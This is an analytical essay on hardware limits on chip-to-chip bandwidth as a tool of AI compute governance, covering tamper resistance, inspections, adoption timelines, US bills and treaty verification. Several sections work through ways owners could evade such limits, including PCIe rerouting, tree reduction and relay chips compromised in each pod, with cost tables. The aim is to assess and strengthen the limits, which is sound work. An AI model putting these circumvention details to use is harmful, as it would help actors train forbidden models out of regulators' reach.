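Sending traffic over PCIe to avoid a limit on the fast links between chips would slow some kinds of traffic much more than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 64 GB/s in each direction for an H100's PCIe connection and 450 GB/s each way for its NVLink, so tensor parallelism over PCIe would have about a seventh of its usual bandwidth. Gradient synchronisation needs far less. In DeepSeek's training run, it required each chip to send about 66 MB/s, roughly a thousandth of what the PCIe connection can carry. A limit that covered only the fast links would therefore hardly affect gradient synchronisation,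 which is the traffic it was meant to stop.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to PCIe as a deterrent. This would slow tensor parallelism, which exchanges data at every layer, but would do little to slow gradient synchronisation, because pods could pass their sums up and down a tree instead of around a ring. If each transfer took a millisecond longer, a ring of 1,400 pods would need nearly three extra seconds per exchange. A tree would need only about 22 transfers in a row, which would add about 22 milliseconds to a training step that might last ten seconds.

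Capping the port's data rate would work better, but the accelerator also uses that port to load models and access the server's ordinary memory, and a low cap in both directions would interfere with those uses.

Other routes are easy to overlook. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that some physical channels may be hard to detect. One example is a signal hidden in a machine's power consumption, though it would probably be far too slow to carry gradients. A forgotten management network is a more realistic worry.

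### One compromised chip in each pod

If the limit covers every port, an attacker has to tamper with something, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of devices might be enough. The rules allow the chips in each pod to average their gradients with one another at full speed. A compromised chip in each pod can then exchange the result with compromised chips in other pods and send the overall average back to its own pod. The other chips do nothing forbidden and can't detect the tampering, because exchanging gradients within a pod is normal.

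An attacker has no such shortcut around a licence for computing, because an unlicensed chip does no useful work however many neighbouring chips have been unlocked. The next table compares the two for an owner of 100,000 accelerators. Its last column divides a budget of $1 billion, the amount Petrie imagines for a secret project to unlock chips.

| Mechanism | Chips to compromise | Budget for each |
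|---|---|---|
| Licence in every chip | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Limit around pods of 8 | 12,500 | $80,000 |
| Limit around pods of 72 | 1,389 | $720,000 |
| Limit around pods of 256 | 391 | $2.6 million |
| Limit around pods of 9,216 | 11 | $91 million |

With pods of 72, the limit would be as secure as a licence only if each chip were 72 times as expensive to break. Petrie's stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A relay attack on this owner's racks would need only 1,389 broken chips, so a design could meet that goal and still fail to limit communication between pods.

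The table assumes every chip costs the same to break. In practice, most of the money might go into finding a method, after which each further chip could be cheap to break. The number of chips would then matter much less, and a licence would lose most of its advantage. O'Gara and colleagues accordingly make their point about tampering that is "feasible but costly".

### When the relay is too slow

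A relay has to carry the traffic of a whole pod, which can be more than one chip's connection can handle. The number of relays each pod needs is roughly:

- 2 × size of the update ÷ (speed of one relay × time between exchanges)

The factor of two comes from passing the data around a ring. The table shows the slowdown for the model from the previous section, with one trillion parameters, one byte per parameter in each update and ten seconds per training step. Each pod has a single relay, and the chips compute and communicate at the same time.

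| Connection between pods | Time for one exchange | Slowdown, exchanging at every step | Slowdown, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay at 50 GB/s | 40 seconds | 4 | none |
| Relay at 1.25 GB/s | 27 minutes | 160 | none |
| Relay at 125 MB/s | 4.4 hours | 1,600 | 3.2 |
| No relay, limit of 1 MB/s | 23 days | 200,000 | 400 |

In ordinary training, a single relay per pod with a fast network card is a bottleneck. Using four per pod would remove the bottleneck, but would require compromising about 5,600 of the 100,000 chips. In low-communication training, one relay per pod is more than enough, even if its connection is 40 times slower.

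A relay would also help with models too large for one pod, which the limit otherwise restricts most severely. In Lucid Computing's example of a 60-trillion-parameter model spread over 36 racks, each rack in the middle of the chain would have to send:

- 432,000 tokens per second × 2 × 32,768 bytes ≈ 28 GB/s

One relay at 50 GB/s could carry that. Without it, a limit of 125 MB/s would slow the same run more than 200-fold.

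Group keys, which let only the members of a pod read its traffic, don't prevent this attack, because a compromised member already has the key and can decrypt the data before passing it on. The keys do force the attacker to compromise a member, since an ordinary computer plugged into the network would receive only unreadable data. A guarantee processor could make the attack harder still by keeping the key away from the accelerator, so that compromising the accelerator alone would not be enough to get data out of the pod.

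The more effective remedy is a second limit that the compromised chip can't switch off. If all of a pod's cables pass through a guarded traffic shaper, the relay has no more bandwidth than the shaper allows. The attacker would then have to defeat a chip and a shaper in every pod, or lay a cable that the guards don't notice. Smaller pods would also help, though they make it harder to serve large models.

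### Enclosures that react

Most physical defences start with a sealed enclosure around the chip. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several properties that people often confuse. A tamper-proof device resists any relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant one is too expensive for some attackers to break into, but not all. Tamper-evident hardware can be opened, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply tell that it has been. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to tampering, for example by deleting its keys.

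The enclosure could detect an intrusion with a fine electrical mesh that breaks when someone cuts through it. It could also measure how radio waves reflect inside, since opening the case would change the pattern. In the design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, an alarm erases the secrets on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs their reports. It can also permanently disable the accelerator by burning out many fuses. O'Gara and colleagues mention more drastic responses, such as a thin layer of reactive material that destroys the chip with heat.

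Erasing keys is enough only if the chip can't do fast work without them. Otherwise, the attacker would have what they wanted, an accelerator that has lost its identity but can still compute and communicate.

Many of these defences need electricity, so an attacker could wait until the chip is switched off. A battery can keep them powered, even during shipping. Alternatively, the chip can derive its secret key by measuring tiny manufacturing variations in its enclosure. The key then doesn't exist while the power is off, and damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can't recreate the key.

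False alarms are a serious problem. If the response to tampering destroyed the chip, and one chip in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year. With an enclosure around a whole rack, a single false alarm could disable 72 working chips. The enclosure would also keep technicians from making repairs.

Existing enclosures are a poor guide to how well this would work. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and must shed the heat without a hole in the barrier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes making such protection compatible with AI accelerators, affordable, and practical at scale as an outstanding challenge.

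### Many locks on one chip

Petrie's design relies more on having thousands of security blocks than on a barrier. An attacker usually needs to defeat a computer system's defenses only once, while the defenders must succeed every time, but having so many blocks reverses this. The designers could use several kinds of block so that no single flaw would open all of them, and could make the blocks run their checks at random times so that one electrical disturbance couldn't affect all the checks at once.

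Ansari doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against tampering. Smart cards and payment terminals devote a lot of extra circuitry to hiding their power use and detecting disturbances. But the chip has room for larger blocks, since even at ten times the planned size, 10,000 blocks would use only 5% of an H100's transistors.

Putting several blocks on every path out of the chip would make each relay harder to create, but an attacker would still need only one relay per pod.

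O'Gara and colleagues also think the short working life of AI chips, which they put at around three years, offers some protection. If each new generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to start again. But an owner who has already broken the mechanism in one generation can keep using those chips and link more pods of them in the meantime.

### Inspections and spot checks

Inspectors can open a random sample of chips to look for compromised ones. The next table assumes that they open 300 of the owner's 100,000 chips, that tampering is always visible, and that the owner can't hide the compromised chips. It also shows how long the linked racks would need to reach 10²⁶ operations, using the chip speed assumed earlier and Epoch AI's trend for the computing wasted by averaging many copies.

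| Racks linked | Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes one | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.6% | 6 years |
| 10 | 10 | 3% | 21 months |
| 100 | 100 | 26% | 3 months |
| 1,389 | 1,389 | 98% | 12 days |

Inspectors would usually miss small violations, but these would gain the owner little. If the owner linked the whole site, the inspectors' sample would almost certainly include evidence of it, although the training run could be over before they arrived. Linking 100 racks is a harder case, because three monthly rounds of inspection would have only about a 60% chance of finding anything before the run finished.

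Opening chips to inspect them is expensive and may destroy them, so a seal whose damage is visible from the outside would let inspectors check more chips. Electronic tests are a weaker substitute for physical inspection, because a compromised chip could stay within the limit only while it was being tested.

Other evidence could come from people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three rely on chips or attached devices, and they expect these to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The other three (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work) need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal those accomplices are. Modifying 1,389 chips and connecting them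 in secret would take more people than modifying two.

### Must tampering be impossible?

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Standard for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or reporting | altered firmware, flaws in licence checks, disguised workloads | cheating costs more than complying |
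| Well-funded groups outside government | inferring keys from power use or radio emissions, disturbing the power supply | cheating costs more than complying |
| States with semiconductor laboratories | editing circuits, reverse engineering, back doors added during manufacture | tampering leaves evidence |

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether states are diverting nuclear material. A state that attacked its own chips might succeed, but it would risk discovery. Ansari adds that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The greater danger is a back door added at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

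*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, sets a much higher standard. There must be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The memo argues that punishment after the fact may be useless if breaking the rule leads to a catastrophe, and that governments would hold back only if confident that no rival could secretly go ahead.

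The relay attack weakens Ansari's argument about scale. Compromising 1,389 chips may be implausible, but a state laboratory could manage the 11 needed for pods of 9,216. Evidence of tampering also deters only attackers who care about being found out. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish states that cheat covertly from those that attack the hardware openly, and a broken seal does nothing to stop the second kind.

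The memo's standard is hard to verify because nobody can show that no viable attack exists, only that the attacks tried so far have failed, and few have been tried on hardware of this kind. The memo also does not cover the security of the assembly chain, including the factory back doors that worry Ansari most. Even a perfect enclosure would not prevent low-communication training that stayed under the limit.

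If chips are exported to a country without inspectors, nobody will see evidence of tampering, so the hardware has to come close to the memo's standard. At a guarded site, it may be enough for tampering to leave visible evidence, provided that inspectors come often and a shaper outside the pods slows any relay. A shaper that limits traffic to 125 MB/s would make the one-trillion-parameter run only about three times slower, which gives inspectors little extra time. At 1 MB/s, the run would take hundreds of times longer, and even a yearly inspection could find the tampering before training finished.

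## What would it take to build and adopt such limits?

A limit built into new chips would probably take five to eight years to reach most of the world's AI hardware, and no manufacturer has announced that it has started building one. The US Congress is close to requiring a way to check where exported chips are, but none of the measures before it would limit how the chips communicate. An agreement between rival states would also be difficult because each would have to trust hardware that the other might have designed.

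### Five to eight years

According to Ansari, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop governance functions inside the chip, and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If a firm started in January 2027, the first chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

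Ansari cites the estimate for circuits that count a chip's operations. These circuits rank one level higher on the readiness scale than limits on communication between chips, so the upper end of the range is the safer guess for such limits. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post, takes about a year off the time for the most secure version because of progress since 2024. But it points out that the CNAS estimate seems to assume chip companies lead the work, which they have not done so far for protection against tampering.

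Four years seems a reasonable estimate of how long chips with the limit would take to spread, if O'Gara and colleagues are right that an AI chip works for about three years. The table shows what share of all computing power would have the limit if every new chip had it from a given date. Its lifetimes and growth rates are illustrative.

| Working life of a chip | Computing power sold each year | Share with the limit after 2 years | After 4 years |
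|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | constant | 67% | 100% |
| 6 years | constant | 33% | 67% |
| 3 years | doubles every year | 86% | 100% |
| 6 years | doubles every year | 76% | 95% |

These averages don't reflect the owners who matter most, those who want to train a forbidden model. They have a strong reason to keep old chips running, and could buy more while the new ones were still in development. If an owner had 100,000 unrestricted accelerators and 5% failed each year, about 81,000 would still work after four years. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over a month, even at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s.

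The delay also makes a permanent limit harder to set, because designers who chose one in 2027 would have to guess what low-communication training could do in 2035.

### Chips already in use

A firmware update can change how a finished chip uses its existing circuits, such as the H100's traffic counters, but it can't add new ones. An update might make the chip report its traffic in signed statements or limit its links to a lower speed. It could not add a sealed enclosure, or a separate circuit that would keep the limit in place if someone found a flaw in the firmware.

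Chip owners have little reason to install such an update, so the manufacturer would need a way to pressure them, such as refusing support to anyone who declined. This could work with a large cloud company but not with a smuggler.

Checking a chip's location is much easier to add afterwards. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. No comparable check exists for communication, because a distant server can't time the data that two chips in the same building send each other.

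NVIDIA already sells location checks as software. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers this week*. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where.

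### What chip makers would gain and lose

Supporters of on-chip rules present them as a substitute for broad sales bans. CNAS argued in 2024 that broad export controls are hard to enforce and that governments could instead use software to update rules built into secure chips. Baker and colleagues add that current controls affect harmless uses in more than a dozen countries. If exporters could verify how customers used their chips, they might earn more while governments still met their security aims.

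The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes a similar case for location checks. It argues that without them, officials must either restrict exports so broadly that customers turn to Chinese chips or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. An interconnect limit could in principle go further and let a government allow sales even to buyers it distrusts, because the limit restricts what they can do with the chips. It would not affect customers with too few chips to fill a pod.

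This bargain works only if governments relax the bans in return. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, the AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that an updated version would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. Unless such a ban exempts chips with a limit, a manufacturer gains nothing by building one in.

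Customers would not pay for an interconnect limit, because it protects other people from the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues note that some on-chip security features are already common, because those features protect the owner from hackers. To make up for the lack of demand, CNAS recommended advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it. Its report also called for a group of government agencies, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to coordinate policy.

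The industry's best-documented objection concerns location tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account. NVIDIA's own announcement two weeks later makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible. It doesn't settle whether interconnect limits are feasible, because software installed on a cooperative customer's machines can't be relied on to enforce such limits against a hostile customer.

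Other objections carry over more directly:

- **Cost.** O'Gara and colleagues list the cost, the effect on operations and the lead time among the open questions.
- **Security.** A function that can slow a chip gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole the authority's key or found a flaw in the check might be able to disrupt thousands of customers at once.
- **Foreign sales.** Some industry groups fear that even location tracking would hamper American sales abroad, though companies that support the requirement reject this, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.
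- **Power.** Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because whoever can switch off chips around the world has leverage that many states will not accept. Proposals to share this authority among several countries exist, but nobody has designed one in detail.

The last objection depends on how broad the mechanism is. A fixed set that allows no repairs gives nobody power after the sale, and an auditor would have only one function to check. A guarantee processor that accepts new rules can keep up with new training methods, but the owner must trust every future rule as well as the present one. An adjustable cap with a guaranteed minimum lies in between.

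### What US law requires

By early December 2026, no US law required or funded a limit on communication between chips. The closest measure was the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, the sponsors won the consent of the last lawmaker they needed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland reported that negotiators had made minimal changes to the measure.

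In June, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed version of the text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's defence bill. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" meant to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Exporters could meet the requirement with regular audits, statements from a trusted operator or timed signals.

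Several provisions make the text a poor basis for an interconnect limit:

- It does not direct officials to require anything that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", and gives kill switches as an example. A cap on links hinders the chip by design.
- The first round of mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law.
- The final rule is due within a year, while the shortest estimate for developing on-chip functions is 18 months.
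- It excludes chips inside the United States and chips that mainly route network traffic.

The first provision governs how officials may read this Act, so it is not an outright ban. Another clause preserves their other enforcement powers under export law. The Commerce Department could perhaps still set a bandwidth threshold, as it did in 2022, but only under those older powers.

The original bill, in a text published by the House Select Committee on China, would have had officials study ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Workload verification could have included telling training from inference. Huizenga's version mentions neither subject, but it keeps a yearly study of methods to prevent tampering, including what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. That cost estimate would also be useful for judging interconnect limits.

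The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost $12 million through 2031. That money would pay for the equivalent of ten officials and would not fund any engineering.

A new Commerce Department rule comes closer to the purpose of an interconnect limit, though it works through licences and not through hardware. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on the government's scale of total processing performance. An H800 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to:

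- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule limits the size of the cluster a Chinese company can easily rent. Enforcing it depends on the operator's records and what inspectors can find out, which is the weakness that on-chip limits were meant to remove.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The licence would control whether a chip may run, not how many other chips it may work with. But it would need the same signed permissions and protected keys as an adjustable cap, so building the licence system could provide much of the groundwork for a cap.

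### Limits between rivals

Baker and colleagues say each of their six ways of checking compliance with an international agreement could in principle provide evidence even if the others failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | the chip records traces of its own work | states may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
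| Network taps | devices that both sides have vetted read the data between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Physical sensors | instruments measure power use, for example, and trusted computers check it against the declared work | needs separate trusted computers and unsolved technical work |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff can report violations safely | depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
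| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff say | accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | agencies gather their own evidence | other states find the results hard to check |

Unlike all six, an interconnect limit prevents a violation instead of providing evidence of one. A limit built into the chip would still have the first layer's problem with suppliers. China would have to believe that chips designed by an American company contained no hidden way to shut them down, and the United States would have to believe that the limit in chips designed by a Chinese company had no secret bypass. Testing how the chip behaves could not reassure either side, because a back door can stay inactive until someone sends the right signal.

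Baker and colleagues list research that could ease this distrust. One task is to find a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. Another is to write open designs for secure boot and tamper protection, have experts from all sides examine them, and persuade the leading manufacturers to use them. They urge caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

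Despite these problems, a limit in the chip could help in a hidden data centre, because taps and sensors work only at sites that inspectors know about. Pods of capped chips there would still be unable to train together at full speed, provided that nobody had tampered with them and the site contained no older chips.

A crisis can make rivals cooperate quickly, as Baker and colleagues point out with the Cuban missile crisis, but engineers can't develop new hardware that fast. If governments began the engineering only after signing a treaty, they would have to rely for years on guards, external devices and the three layers that depend on people.

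### States that make their own chips

A limit in exported chips does nothing to chips that the buyer's own industry produces. Even much slower domestic chips could defeat its purpose. Take a state with 100,000 foreign accelerators in racks of 72, limited to 1 MB/s per rack, and 100,000 domestic ones that are a tenth as fast but can communicate freely. For the one-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, the two groups would train at roughly these speeds:

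- foreign chips: 0.9 racks' worth of useful work
- domestic chips: 100,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 72 ≈ 139 racks' worth

The state would do best to run inference for its users on the capped foreign chips and train models on its domestic ones. Moving inference to the imports would even free domestic chips for training.

Opponents of sales bans argue that shutting NVIDIA out of China lets Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, grow in a protected home market. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the new bills. Selling China chips with communication limits would only partly address this argument, because NVIDIA could compete for customers who run models, but Huawei would face little competition for customers who train them.

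Governments still have some influence over chips designed elsewhere, because few factories can make them. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could produce chips below 14 nanometres, a measure of how fine the manufacturing process is. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated production. The November rule already uses this influence for another purpose, by requiring factories to get a licence before delivering certain advanced chips unless the government has approved or authorised the designer. The same countries could in theory bar their factories from making any AI chip without a limit.

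That influence will shrink as more countries build advanced factories. Ansari expects it to last about as long as it would take to develop and spread the necessary mechanisms, so governments that start late could finish a design but be unable to impose it. Once the influence is gone, a state with its own factories would have to install the limit voluntarily and let others check it. It would be very unlikely to agree while its rival's chips remained unrestricted at home, as they would under Huizenga's text.
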